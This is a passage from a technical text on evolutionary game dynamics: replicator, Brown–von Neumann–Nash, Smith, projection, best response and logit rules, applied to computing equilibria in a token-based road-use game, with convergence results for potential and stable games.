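2. Every strict Nash equilibrium, where each alternative action is worse than the one in use, attracts all paths that start close enough to it.
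3. If a path starts with every action in use and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, where stable means that paths starting close enough to the point stay close to it.

Hofbauer and Sigmund state the theorem for static games with a payoff matrix. The last two statements also hold for dynamic population games and have a short proof. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2018) uses the same argument for games with finitely many players.

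At a rest point the state distribution is stationary, and every action in use has an action value of exactly V(x). If the point is not an equilibrium, some unused action a must therefore have Q(x, a) > V(x). Both sides are continuous in the social state, so Q(x, a) exceeds V(x) by at least some c > 0 throughout a small neighbourhood of the point. If a path starts in this neighbourhood with a small positive probability on a, that probability grows at least as fast as e^(ηct) while the path stays there. The probability cannot exceed 1, so the path must eventually leave. This is true however close to the point the path starts, so the point is unstable. A path with every action in use also cannot converge to the point, because it would then have to stay in the neighbourhood from some time on.

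The second statement does not carry over unchanged, because strict optimality keeps the policy in place but the state distribution may still drift away. For example, when no one is infected, going out as usual can be strictly optimal and the distribution is stationary, but a few infections may grow into an epidemic.

None of the four statements guarantees that a path converges. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, replicator paths circle the equilibrium forever. The converses also fail. In the coordination game with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂, the mixed equilibrium at x₁ = 2/3 is a rest point, but a path reaches it only by starting there. A path from x₁ = 0.6 goes to 0, and one from 0.7 goes to 1.

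### An unused action never returns

The factor π(a | x) keeps probabilities from becoming negative, but it also causes the rule's main fault, which is that an action with probability zero stays at probability zero however high its payoff. According to Sandholm, the rest points are exactly the equilibria of the game that remains after deleting all unused actions.

Every pure policy, which picks a single action in each state, is a rest point when combined with a state distribution that it keeps constant. A game with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure policies and at least as many rest points. Most of these rest points are not equilibria. If payoffs and transitions did not depend on the other agents, exactly one of the 59,049 policies would be optimal, barring ties.

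The token game has two pure policies, and the replicator stops at both even though neither is an equilibrium. When nobody drives and everybody holds a token, the first driver would gain 1. When every holder drives and a third of the population holds tokens, waiting is better by 0.126. The only other rest point is the true equilibrium at π = 0.5.

A false rest point is easy to recognise once Q is known, because a rest point is an equilibrium exactly when no unused action has a positive lead over the average. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that this lead is an eigenvalue of the linearised system, the rate at which a tiny amount of the unused action would grow. At the two false rest points of the token game, the leads are 1 and 0.126.

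### Slow escapes

In theory, starting slightly away from a false rest point is enough to escape it, but the escape may take a long time. Suppose everybody holds a token and π starts at 0.000001. Driving leads by almost exactly 1, so with η = 1, π grows roughly like eᵗ. Growing by a factor of 10,000, to 0.01, takes about 9 time units, or 97 steps of length 0.1. Making the starting value ten times smaller adds another 2.3 time units. Near the other false rest point the lead is only 0.126, so the share of holders who wait takes about 73 time units to grow by the same factor.

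A run can get into this position even if it starts from a sensible policy. Dividing the replicator equation by π(a) and comparing two actions gives

d/dt ln[π(a)/π(b)] = η[Q(a) − Q(b)].

The logarithm of the ratio thus adds up all past differences in action value. An action that trails by 1 for 20 time units shrinks relative to the other by a factor of about 500 million. If it then leads by 1, it needs another 20 time units to restore the original ratio.

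Slow escapes also make the stopping test in the loop unreliable. With π = 0.000001 and everybody holding a token, the change in policy and the net flow are both about 0.000001. A program with a tolerance of 0.00001 would stop on its first pass and report an empty road as the equilibrium. A better test for the policy is whether the largest value of Q(x, a) − V(x) over all states and actions, including unused ones, is close to zero. Here that value is 1, so the program would keep running.

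### The discrete form: multiplicative weights

If we hold Q fixed during a step of length h, the equation for the logarithm of the ratio has an exact solution. Writing s = hη for the step size, the new policy is

π⁺(a | x) = π(a | x) exp(s Q(x, a)) / Σ π(b | x) exp(s Q(x, b)), with the sum running over all actions b in state x.

Computer scientists call this update multiplicative weights. It gives a valid policy for any step size, but a step that is too large can overshoot the equilibrium. In the token game, starting from π = 0.2 with s = 0.1, the odds of driving rise from 0.25 to 0.2569, so π becomes 0.2044. The simple step gives 0.2043.

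An older discrete form multiplies each share by its payoff instead of the payoff's exponential. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, derives the replicator dynamics from such a process, in which a small fraction of the population plays in each short interval and leaves offspring in proportion to its payoffs. This form requires non-negative payoffs, but action values are often negative. Adding a large constant to all of them removes the negative values but slows the process, because it shrinks the relative differences between payoffs. For example, adding 100 to payoffs of 1 and 2 reduces their ratio from 2 to about 1.01. With exponentials, a constant added to every action's value in a state cancels out.

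The multiplicative weights update is also the solution of an optimisation problem. Among all probability distributions p over the actions in a state, it picks the one that maximises

Σ p(a)Q(x, a) − (1/s) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/π(a | x)].

The first sum is the expected action value. The second is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from the current policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) equal to a common constant gives p(a) proportional to π(a | x) exp(s Q(x, a)), which is the update above. An ordinary gradient step penalises the squared distance from the current point. Methods that use another measure of distance, such as relative entropy, are called mirror ascent. The step improves an individual agent's payoff with the social state held fixed, but it does not generally improve the population's payoff, which ends up at zero in the token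 game.

The penalty explains both the slow escapes and the false rest points. For small changes, it is proportional to the sum of (change in probability)²/(current probability). The penalty for raising a probability by 0.0001 is therefore a thousand times larger when the current probability is 0.0005 than when it is 0.5, and the penalty for giving any probability to an action that has none is infinite.

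After many steps from a uniform policy, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of s times the sum of its past values. This policy maximises the expected value of that sum plus 1/s times the policy's entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The sum can keep growing while the weight on entropy stays at 1/s, so entropy has less effect over time and does not bias the limit if the run converges.

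### When rounding creates a false rest point

In exact arithmetic, an action that starts with a positive probability always keeps one, but computers round very small numbers to zero. The smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵ in single precision and 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ in double precision. An action whose payoff stays 1 below the average reaches these limits after roughly 103 and 744 time units, respectively, and one that stays 10 below reaches them in a tenth of the time. Once the probability is rounded to zero, replicator dynamics can't raise it again, even if the action later becomes the best one.

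An action can disappear sooner in a program that stores only π and computes the other action's probability as 1 − π. Double precision rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, so the other action disappears after its payoff has trailed by 1 for about 37 time units. A single oversized step can also eliminate an action if the program sets negative probabilities to zero.

Storing the logarithms of the weights solves this problem. Each step then adds sQ(x, a) to the stored logarithm. The program takes exponentials only when it needs the policy, and first subtracts the largest logarithm in that state to prevent overflow. A weight of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ is stored as about −921, which is well within floating-point range. The action can regain probability once its logarithm catches up with the others, but this takes as long as it would in exact arithmetic.

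### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to start from a policy that gives every action in every state a positive probability, and the uniform policy is the natural choice. If the run then converges, the folk theorem guarantees that the limit is an equilibrium, but the policy at which the program stops may not be one.

A floor keeps every probability above some small number, for example by raising anything below 0.001 to 0.001 and rescaling the rest. If an action at this floor has a value 1 higher than the others, its probability reaches 0.01 in only about 2.4 time units. The floor does not move an equilibrium in which all probabilities are well above it, but it makes agents take bad actions one time in a thousand. If each mistake lowers the payoff by 1 and α is 0.9, the expected loss over an agent's future is about 0.01. Setting the floored probabilities to zero at the end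 and recomputing Q shows whether the resulting policy is an equilibrium.

Mutation adds a small constant inflow to every action. In Hofbauer and Sigmund's version, with n actions and a mutation rate ε, the rule becomes

H = π(a | x)[Q(x, a) − V(x)] + ε[1 − nπ(a | x)].

An action with probability zero now grows at rate ε. Setting H to zero gives Q(x, a) − V(x) = nε − ε/π(a | x), so at a rest point every action's value exceeds the average by less than nε. With three actions and ε = 0.001, no one-step deviation gains as much as 0.003, and with α = 0.9 no deviation of any length gains more than 0.03. As ε shrinks to zero, any limit of these rest points is an exact equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund use this to prove that every matrix game has an equilibrium. For a fixed ε, mutation keeps bad actions in use, and an action whose value is 1 below the average keeps a probability of about ε.

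Bournez and Cohen instead add random mutation to an algorithm for players who observe only their own costs. In each round, one randomly chosen player shifts its probabilities towards the action it has just played, with a larger shift if the cost was lower. As the step size b shrinks, the path of the unmodified algorithm approaches a replicator path and has the same false rest points. They note that an earlier convergence theorem for a similar algorithm was wrong for this reason. In their modified version, the player sometimes takes a much smaller step, of size b², towards an action picked uniformly at random, so the algorithm eventually leaves every false rest point. But with b = 0.001, the new action starts with a probability of about 0.000001, the same as in the slow escape above.

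Regularisation replaces Q(x, a) in the rule by Q(x, a) − τ ln π(a | x), for a small positive τ. The added term is an entropy bonus that grows without limit as an action becomes rare. An action with probability exactly zero still stays there, but one with a tiny positive probability can grow much faster. With τ = 0.1, the probability of driving in the token game takes about 39 time units to grow from 10⁻³⁰⁰ to 0.01, compared with 686 without the bonus. However, the rule now comes to rest where π(a | x) is proportional to exp(Q(x, a)/τ), so agents play every action with some probability, including those with lower Q. With two actions and τ = 0.1, an action whose Q is 1 below the other's gets a probability of 0.00005, but one whose Q is only 0.1 below gets 0.27. Unlike the effect of the entropy term in multiplicative weights, this bias does not fade unless the user lowers τ during the run.

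The token game happens to hide these shifts, because mutation and the entropy bonus both push towards a uniform policy, and its equilibrium of π = 0.5 is already uniform. If the road is slightly more sensitive to traffic, so that a trip is worth 1 − 5m, a fifth of the population drives in equilibrium, with π = 1/3 and d = 0.6. For this version the remedies compare as follows:

| Rule | Time from π = 0.000001 to 0.01 | Resting value of π |
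|---|---|---|
| Plain replicator | 9.3 | 0.333 |
| Floor of 0.001 | 2.4 | 0.333 |
| Mutation, ε = 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.345 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.380 |

In the second row, the floor raises π to 0.001 at once. Smaller settings reduce the shift but lengthen the escape. With τ = 0.01, the entropy bonus leaves π at 0.339, but the escape takes 8.5 time units. A user can start with a large ε or τ and lower it gradually, but must then choose a schedule. Mutation shifts the answer because it introduces unused actions regardless of their payoffs, whereas rules with Nash stationarity, such as Smith's, introduce them only when their payoffs are higher.

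## Rules that can bring back unused actions: Brown–von Neumann–Nash, Smith, projection and smoothed best response

Several rules bring back an unused action only when it compares well with what agents already do. These rules differ mainly in which comparison agents make.

### Revision protocols

Sandholm derives these rules from revision protocols. A revision protocol gives the rate ρ(a, b) at which agents who use action a switch to action b, and this rate may depend on the action values and the current policy. One can picture every agent carrying an alarm clock that rings at random moments. When it rings, the agent considers switching, and the probability that it moves from a to b is proportional to ρ(a, b). In a large population the randomness averages out, and the policy in a given state changes at the rate

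π̇(a) = Σ π(b) ρ(b, a) − π(a) Σ ρ(a, b), with both sums running over all actions b.

The first sum counts agents arriving at a, and the second counts agents leaving it. The formulas in this section omit the common factor η.

The notation [z]₊ means max(z, 0). The replicator has the protocol ρ(a, b) = π(b)[Q(b) − Q(a)]₊, in which the factor π(b) keeps an unused action at zero. None of the protocols below has this factor.

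A small example shows how the rules differ. In some state, actions A, B and C have values of 3, 2 and 0. Nobody uses A, half the agents use B and half use C, so the average value V is 1. Under the replicator, B's share grows at a rate of 0.5, C's share shrinks at the same rate, and A's share stays at zero although A is the best action.

### Brown–von Neumann–Nash: beating the average

George Brown and John von Neumann published this rule in 1950 to prove that symmetric zero-sum games have a value and to calculate it. A year later, John Nash used a discrete version in a proof that equilibria exist. According to Sandholm, researchers then forgot the rule for forty years.

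Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, an agent picks an action at random from the full list and compares its value with the population average. If the action's value is above the average, the agent switches to it with a probability proportional to the difference. The agent ignores the value of its current action, so it may even leave the best action for another that is above average.

Let L(a) = [Q(a) − V]₊ be the lead of action a, and let K be the sum of all the leads. The rule is

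π̇(a) = L(a) − π(a)K.

An action with a lead gains agents at the rate L(a), however few use it, and every action loses agents in proportion to its probability, at the same rate K. In the example, the leads of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, so K = 3 and their probabilities change at rates of 2, −0.5 and −1.5. B shrinks although it is above average, because it has half the agents and A gains agents faster.

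The proof of Nash stationarity starts at an equilibrium, where no action beats the average, so all the leads are 0 and nothing moves. Away from equilibrium, some action has a lead, so K is positive. Since V is an average over the actions in use, at least one of these has a value no higher than V. That action gains no agents and loses them at the rate π(a)K, so the policy is not at rest. *Finite Composite Games* (Sorin and Wan, 2015) gives this argument and similar ones for the other rules. *Brown-von Neumann-Nash Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Oechssler and Riedel, 2005) extends the result to games with a continuum of actions, such as prices or quantities, provided that payoffs are continuous.

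Sandholm's main objection to the rule as a model of behaviour is that people would find the population average hard to observe. This is not a problem in a program, because the loop computes V anyway. The extra work is a subtraction and a comparison for each action, plus one sum.

Nash's discrete version is also useful in a program. With a step size s added, it reads

π⁺(a) = (π(a) + sL(a)) / (1 + sK).

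For any step size, the new probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. In the token game, a step of 0.1 from the earlier starting point, d = 0.8 and π = 0.2, raises π to 0.217.

The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule is good at introducing actions but slow to finish removing bad ones. As a bad action becomes rare, the average payoff rises towards the best payoff, and agents switch away more slowly because the rate depends on the gap between the two. If half the agents start with an action whose payoff is always 1 below that of the only alternative, its share takes 998 time units to fall to 0.001, compared with about 6 under the Smith rule.

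### Smith: comparing actions in pairs

M. J. Smith introduced this rule in 1984 to model how drivers change routes when a road network is out of equilibrium. An agent picks an alternative at random from all actions and compares it with its current action. If the alternative has a higher payoff, the agent switches with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

The protocol is the replicator's without the factor π(b), ρ(a, b) = [Q(b) − Q(a)]₊, which gives

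π̇(a) = Σ π(b)[Q(a) − Q(b)]₊ − π(a) Σ [Q(b) − Q(a)]₊.

In the example, A gains 0.5 from users of B and 1.5 from users of C. B gains 1 from C and loses 0.5 to A. The probabilities of A, B and C therefore change at rates of 2, 0.5 and −2.5, and B grows, whereas it shrinks under Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN).

An unused action can even gain agents while its payoff is below average. Suppose that 90 per cent of agents use A and 10 per cent use C, so that the average payoff is 2.7. B still has a higher payoff than C, so some users of C switch to B, and B's share grows from zero at a rate of 0.2. B disappears later, once the agents have switched to A.

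The proof of Nash stationarity looks at the worst action in use. At an equilibrium no agent can find a better alternative, so nobody moves. Away from equilibrium, some action in use is not the best, and so the lowest-valued action in use is not the best either. Agents leave it for better ones. Nobody joins it, because no agent uses anything worse. Its share falls, and the policy is not at rest. (If several actions tie for worst, the same holds for each of them.)

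Comparing every pair of actions takes work proportional to n² for n actions. Sorting them by value first avoids this. Number the actions from best to worst, so that Q₁ ≥ Q₂ ≥ … ≥ Qₙ. The change in the probability of action k is then

Qₖ S − T − πₖ [U − (k − 1)Qₖ],

where S is the sum of the probabilities of the actions after k in the list, T is the sum of their probabilities times their values, and U is the sum of the values of the actions before k. The program updates these three totals as it goes down the list, so after sorting it needs only one pass. With 1,000 actions there are about 500,000 pairs, but sorting takes only around 10,000 comparisons. For B in the example, S = 0.5, T = 0 and U = 3, and the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5, as before.

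Adding a small amount of the Smith rule to the replicator also produces a rule that rests only at equilibria. Sandholm discusses such hybrids, in which agents mostly imitate but occasionally consider an action from the full list. Both parts have a property that Sandholm calls positive correlation, meaning that the sum Σ π̇(a)Q(a) is positive whenever the rule changes the policy. The Smith part therefore cannot cancel the replicator part while the replicator part is moving. If the replicator part has stopped at a false rest point, the Smith part still moves.

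In the token game, adding 0.01 times the Smith rule to the replicator lets π grow from 0.000001 to 0.01 in about 0.7 time units. This is as fast as mutation with ε = 0.01, but it does not shift the resting value of π.

### Projection: following the payoffs up to the boundary

The projection rule also comes from transport research, where Anna Nagurney and Ding Zhang introduced it in 1997. It moves the policy as closely as possible in the direction of the vector of action values, given that the changes must sum to 0 and no probability may fall below 0.

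If every action is in use, the closest permitted direction is simply

π̇(a) = Q(a) − (the plain average of Q over all actions).

This average gives every action equal weight, whereas V weights actions by how many agents use them.

When some actions are unused, a program has to determine which of their probabilities may change. Lahkar and Sandholm (2008), in *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games*, give an explicit formula for this. It is equivalent to starting with the set of actions in use, going through the unused ones from the highest value down, and adding each one as long as its value exceeds the average of the set so far. The probability of each action in the final set changes at the rate Q(a) minus the set's average, and the other probabilities stay at zero. In the example, the values of B and C average 1, and A's value is higher, so A joins the set. This raises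 the average to 5/3, and the probabilities of A, B and C change at rates of 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67.

The procedure shows why Nash stationarity holds. At a rest point, all the actions in use are in the set, and every action in the set has the same value. An unused action with a higher value would have joined the set and would be growing, so no action is better than those in use, and the rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium all the actions in use have the highest value and no unused action can raise their average, so the state does not change.

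Lahkar and Sandholm also found that behaviour they describe as "revision driven by insecurity" would produce the rule. Agents whose action earns less than the plain average consider leaving it, at a rate inversely proportional to the share of agents who use it. For instance, an agent might look at others at random until it finds one using the same action, and grow keener to switch with every look. If 2 per cent of agents use the action, this takes 50 looks on average. An agent that decides to leave chooses among the above-average actions in proportion to how far each exceeds the average. This is a rather contrived description of people, and it requires a lot of information.

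The factor 1/π(a) in the switching rate cancels the number of agents who can leave, so a rare action loses probability as fast as a common one. The probability of a bad action therefore reaches exactly zero in finite time, and the rates of change of the remaining actions then jump. For example, if A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, their rates of change are again 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. When C reaches zero, it leaves the set and the average rises from 1.67 to 2.5. The rates for A and B become 0.5 and −0.5, so B starts to shrink although no action value has changed.

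Because of these jumps, the standard theorems on differential equations do not apply to the rule, but Lahkar and Sandholm show that exactly one path leads forward from every starting point. Different paths can merge at the boundary, so a path cannot always be traced backwards, but this does not affect a program that only runs forwards.

A program with finite steps can add sQ(a) to each probability and then take the nearest valid policy. It should not apply the formula directly, since a step could make a probability negative. To find the nearest valid policy, the program subtracts the same constant from every entry and sets negative results to zero, with the constant chosen so that the entries sum to 1. It can find the constant quickly by sorting the entries. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02 and s is 0.1, adding sQ gives 0.8, 0.68 and 0.02. The constant is 0.24, and the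 new policy is 0.56, 0.44 and 0.

This step maximises the expected action value minus a penalty of 1/(2s) times the squared distance from the current policy. Unlike the relative entropy in multiplicative weights, this penalty depends only on how much each probability changes, so raising a probability from 0 to 0.01 adds the same penalty as raising it from 0.5 to 0.51.

Sorin and Wan list a second projection rule, which moves the policy towards the valid policy nearest to π + Q. It also has Nash stationarity, and it does not jump at the boundary.

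### Best response: moving towards the best action

The best response rule ignores everything except which action is best. Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui proposed it in 1991. It is close to fictitious play, Brown's method from around 1950 for computing equilibria, in which players respond to the average of their opponents' past choices. When an agent's clock rings, it switches to an action with the highest value, so

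π̇ = β − π,

where β is a policy that uses only best actions. A program needs a single pass through the action values to find the highest.

Nash stationarity follows almost directly from the definition, because the policy can remain constant only if β can equal π, which requires π to use only best actions.

In the earlier token game, jumping all the way to the best response made play alternate forever. This rule moves only a fraction of the way in each step, but its direction still changes abruptly whenever the best action changes. In the example, the shares of A, B and C change at rates of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The rates would be the same if A were worth 2.001 instead of 3, but they would be 0, 0.5 and −0.5 if A were worth 1.999.

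Ties cause another difficulty, because the rule then permits many directions. In the coordination game with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂, a path that starts at the mixed equilibrium may stay there or leave for either pure equilibrium at any time. In the token game, a program that breaks ties by choosing the first action on its list will leave the equilibrium even if it starts there. For example, a step of 0.1 from d = π = 0.5 raises π to 0.55.

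### Smoothed best response and the size of its error

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's smoothed version, from 1998, replaces the best action by a mixture that favours better actions. The most common form is the logit rule:

π̇(a) = σ(a) − π(a), where σ(a) = exp(λQ(a)) / Σ exp(λQ(b)).

The greediness parameter λ sets how strongly the target σ favours actions with high values. The target is uniform when λ = 0 and approaches the best response as λ grows. It depends only on the product λQ, so doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. In the example with λ = 1, the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

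The formula also describes agents who choose the best action after random noise disturbs each value, if the noise has a double exponential distribution. The target changes smoothly with the action values and has no ties to resolve. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) updates the policy in this target form, in a game where agents hold a token called karma. Each step replaces π with a weighted average of π and a target policy, so the result is a valid policy if ηh is at most 1.

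Smoothed best response comes to rest where π = σ. Every action has a positive probability there, including actions that are worse than others, so the rest point is an exact Nash equilibrium only if all the action values in each state happen to be equal. Experimental economists call these rest points quantal response equilibria and use them to describe people who make mistakes.

The size of the error follows from another way of writing the target. Among all policies p, σ maximises

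Σ p(a)Q(a) + (1/λ) × (entropy of p).

A policy that always takes the best action has an entropy of 0, so it scores max Q. The target must score at least as much. Entropy is never greater than ln n for n actions, and at a rest point the expected value of σ is V. Therefore

max Q − V ≤ (ln n)/λ.

A one-step deviation gains at most (ln n)/λ, and a deviation of any length gains at most (ln n)/(λ(1 − α)). With 20 actions, λ = 100 and α = 0.9, these limits are 0.03 and 0.3. To guarantee that no deviation gains more than 0.01, λ would have to be about 3,000.

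The error shows up in the earlier version of the token game where a trip is worth 1 − 5m and the equilibrium is π = 0.333:

| λ | Resting value of π | Gain from the best one-step deviation | Limit (ln 2)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.380 | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.339 | 0.0023 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

The actual gains are well below the limit. Once λ is large, multiplying it by ten divides both the gain and the shift in π by about ten. The replicator with an entropy bonus τ = 1/λ has the same gains and shifts at its rest points, because both rules rest where probabilities are proportional to exp(λQ).

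Raising λ brings back the sharp turns that smoothing was meant to remove. With λ = 1,000, the target probability of driving rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995 as driving's advantage over waiting increases from −0.01 to 0.01.

### All six rules with a single policy number

With only two actions, every rule reduces to a rate of change for π. Let D = Q(use) − Q(wait) be the advantage of using the road, and suppose D is positive. The average value is V = Q(wait) + πD, so using the road beats the average by (1 − π)D. The BNN formula then gives (1 − π)D − π(1 − π)D = (1 − π)²D. Under the Smith rule, the share 1 − π who wait switch at rate D, which gives (1 − π)D. Projection subtracts the unweighted average of the two values from Q(use), which gives D/2.

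The table gives the speeds at two points. At the first, everybody holds a token and hardly anyone drives, with d = 1, π = 0.01 and D ≈ 0.94. The second is close to equilibrium, with d = 0.491, π = 0.5 and D ≈ 0.01.

| Rule | Speed of π when D > 0 | Near the empty road | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | π(1 − π)D | 0.009 | 0.0025 |
| BNN | (1 − π)²D | 0.93 | 0.0025 |
| Smith | (1 − π)D | 0.94 | 0.005 |
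| Projection | D/2 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| Best response | 1 − π | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Logit, λ = 10 | 1/(1 + e^(−λD)) − π | 0.99 | 0.025 |

The projection formula holds as long as π is below 1. When D is negative, π falls, and replacing D with |D| and swapping π and 1 − π gives the first five speeds. The logit formula applies unchanged to either sign of D.

Near the empty road, the five rules of this section are at least 50 times as fast as the replicator. At π = 0, where the replicator is stuck, projection has a speed of 0.5 and the other four have speeds of about 1. Close to equilibrium, the replicator no longer lags, and BNN moves at the same speed as the replicator. Best response still moves at 0.5 there, although driving is better by only 0.01, so a step of ordinary length carries it past the equilibrium.

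### Dominated actions can survive, but not at a rest point

An action is strictly dominated if some other action has a higher payoff whatever the population does. The best response rule eliminates strictly dominated actions, and so does the replicator if all actions are in use at the start. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that a large class of other rules does not always eliminate them.

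Their theorem covers every rule that is continuous, has positive correlation and Nash stationarity, and moves agents to an unused best action whenever the population is out of equilibrium. BNN and Smith meet all four conditions, as do many hybrids that are almost entirely imitation. For each such rule, there is a game in which, from most starting points, a strictly dominated action keeps a share of the population for ever.

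For BNN and Smith, the proof begins with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it. Under both rules, the population cycles in this game without settling. Hofbauer and Sandholm then add a fourth action, "twin", with the same payoffs as scissors. The shares of scissors and twin become equal over time, and the population keeps cycling. Finally, they lower twin's payoff slightly, so that scissors strictly dominates it. A small change in payoffs changes the motion only slightly, so twin survives, and its share repeatedly rises above one sixth. For the general theorem, they replace rock-paper-scissors with a game built so that the population keeps moving under every rule with the four properties.

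The handicap does not have to be tiny. In Sandholm's simulations of the Smith rule, with payoffs of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss, Twin keeps coming back to at least 10 per cent of the population when its handicap is 0.31 or less, and to at least 1 per cent when it is 0.66 or less.

Twin survives because agents compare it with their current action. When scissors does well against the current population, twin does nearly as well, so agents using other actions switch to twin if they happen to consider it. Some later move on to scissors, but only slowly, because the difference in payoff is small. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, trace the effect to an advantage for rare actions. Under the Smith rule, for example, the number of agents who leave an action depends on how many use it, but the number who join does not. They also show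 that dominated actions can survive under some kinds of imitation that favour rare or common actions.

At a rest point of a rule with Nash stationarity, agents use only the best actions, so no dominated action survives. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that dominated actions survive only if payoffs keep changing. If a run of BNN or Smith still gives noticeable weight to an action that is clearly worse than another, the run has not settled, or it stopped before the action faded out. The logit rule is an exception because it keeps some weight on every action even at rest. If an action's payoff is 0.1 below another's, its probability is 37 per cent of the other's with λ = 10, and 0.005 per cent with λ = 100.

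### Properties of the rules

The information column lists what a real agent would need to know to follow the rule. A program already has all of this information, so the other columns matter more for computing an equilibrium. The last column gives the computation per state for n actions once Q and V are known.

| Rule | Nash stationarity | Continuous | Information needed | Do unused actions return? | Work |
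|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | No, it has false rest points | Yes | Own value and that of one agent it meets | Never | n |
| BNN | Yes | Yes | Value of one candidate and the population average | If above the average V | n |
| Smith | Yes | Yes | Own value and that of one candidate | If better than some action in use | n log n |
| Projection | Yes | No, it jumps when an action reaches zero | All values and the popularity of its own action | If above the plain average of the moving actions | n log n |
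| Best response | Yes | No, it jumps when the best action changes | Which action is best | If best | n |
| Logit | Approximate, with an error of at most (ln n)/λ | Yes | All values | Always | n |

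## When the iteration is certain to converge, and when it cycles

If the loop converges under a rule with Nash stationarity, it has found an equilibrium. Whether it converges depends on both the game and the rule. Most convergence proofs use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each social state a number that moves in only one direction along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium. Such a path cannot cycle, because a cycle would return the number to an earlier value. Two large classes of static games have Lyapunov functions that work for most of the rules.

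### Potential games

A static game is a potential game if the payoff Fᵢ(x) to every action i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ of a single function f of the population shares. For the road without tokens, where driving pays 1 − 4m and staying at home pays 0, f = m − 2m².

Along any path, f changes at the rate Σ Fᵢ(x)ẋᵢ. Positive correlation requires this sum to be positive whenever the rule moves the population. Sandholm concludes that under any continuous rule with positive correlation, paths in a potential game approach only rest points. If the rule also has Nash stationarity, they approach only equilibria. Smith and BNN have both properties. The replicator has only positive correlation, so it also increases f but may stop at a rest point that is not an equilibrium. Similar results hold for best response, and the logit rule increases f plus 1/λ times the entropy.

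The test for a potential is whether ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of actions i and j. This means that an extra agent taking action j must affect the payoff to i as much as an extra agent taking i affects the payoff to j. Route choice in a road network of any size passes this test, because two routes affect each other only through the links they share, and an extra car on a shared link delays users of both routes equally.

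The potential generally differs from the average payoff. In the road example, the average payoff m(1 − 4m) is highest when an eighth of the population drives, but the rules increase f, which is highest at a quarter. Sandholm shows that a suitable price makes the potential equal the average payoff. If each driver pays a toll of 4m, which is the loss that one more driver imposes on the others, the payoff to driving becomes 1 − 8m. The potential of the new game is then the original average payoff, and an eighth of the population drives at equilibrium.

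If f has several peaks, the starting point determines which one a path reaches. In the coordination game with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂, f = x₁²/2 + x₂². It equals 0.5 when everybody takes the first action and 1 when everybody takes the second, and it is lowest at the mixed equilibrium, where it equals 1/3. Sandholm shows that an isolated equilibrium attracts nearby paths exactly when it is a local maximum of f. If f is concave, as in road networks where delays rise with traffic, every equilibrium is a global maximum.

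### Stable games

A static game is stable if

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for every two sets of shares x and y,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. It is strictly stable if the expression is negative whenever x and y differ. On the road, raising the share of drivers by Δ lowers the payoff to driving by 4Δ, so the expression is −4Δ² and the game is strictly stable. Other authors call these games contractive or monotone.

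The class contains every potential game with a concave f. It also contains zero-sum games, for which the expression is always 0. Rock-paper-scissors is strictly stable if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, and is not stable if a loss subtracts more.

When the projection rule runs from two starting points, the squared distance between the paths' current states x and y changes at the rate 2(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) while all actions are in use. By definition, this rate is never positive in a stable game, so the paths never move apart.

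The convergence proof for the replicator uses the relative entropy Σ x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ) to measure how far the population state x is from an equilibrium x*. This quantity changes at the rate (x − x*)·F(x). Because x* is an equilibrium, (x − x*)·F(x*) is at most 0, and strict stability makes (x − x*)·(F(x) − F(x*)) negative whenever x differs from x*. The rate is the sum of these two terms, so the relative entropy falls everywhere except at x*. But the relative entropy is infinite if the population does not use some action that x* uses, so the guarantee covers only starting points at which all the equilibrium's actions are in use, as Sandholm states in his version of the theorem.

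Each rule has its own Lyapunov function in stable games:

| Rule | Quantity that falls | Game must be | Can a program compute it during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Relative entropy from the equilibrium | Strictly stable | No, it needs the equilibrium |
| Projection | Squared distance from the equilibrium | Strictly stable | No, it needs the equilibrium |
| BNN | Half the sum of the squared leads over the average | Stable | Yes |
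| Smith | Half the sum of xᵢ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊² over all pairs of actions | Stable | Yes |
| Best response | The largest lead over the average | Stable | Yes |
| Logit | The target's advantage over the current shares, with entropy counted in | Stable | Yes |

The last four are useful as diagnostics for static games. If one of them rises during a run, either the time step is too large or the game is not stable. For best response, the largest lead is also guaranteed to shrink at a rate at least equal to its size, so after 10 time units it is below 0.005 per cent of its initial value.

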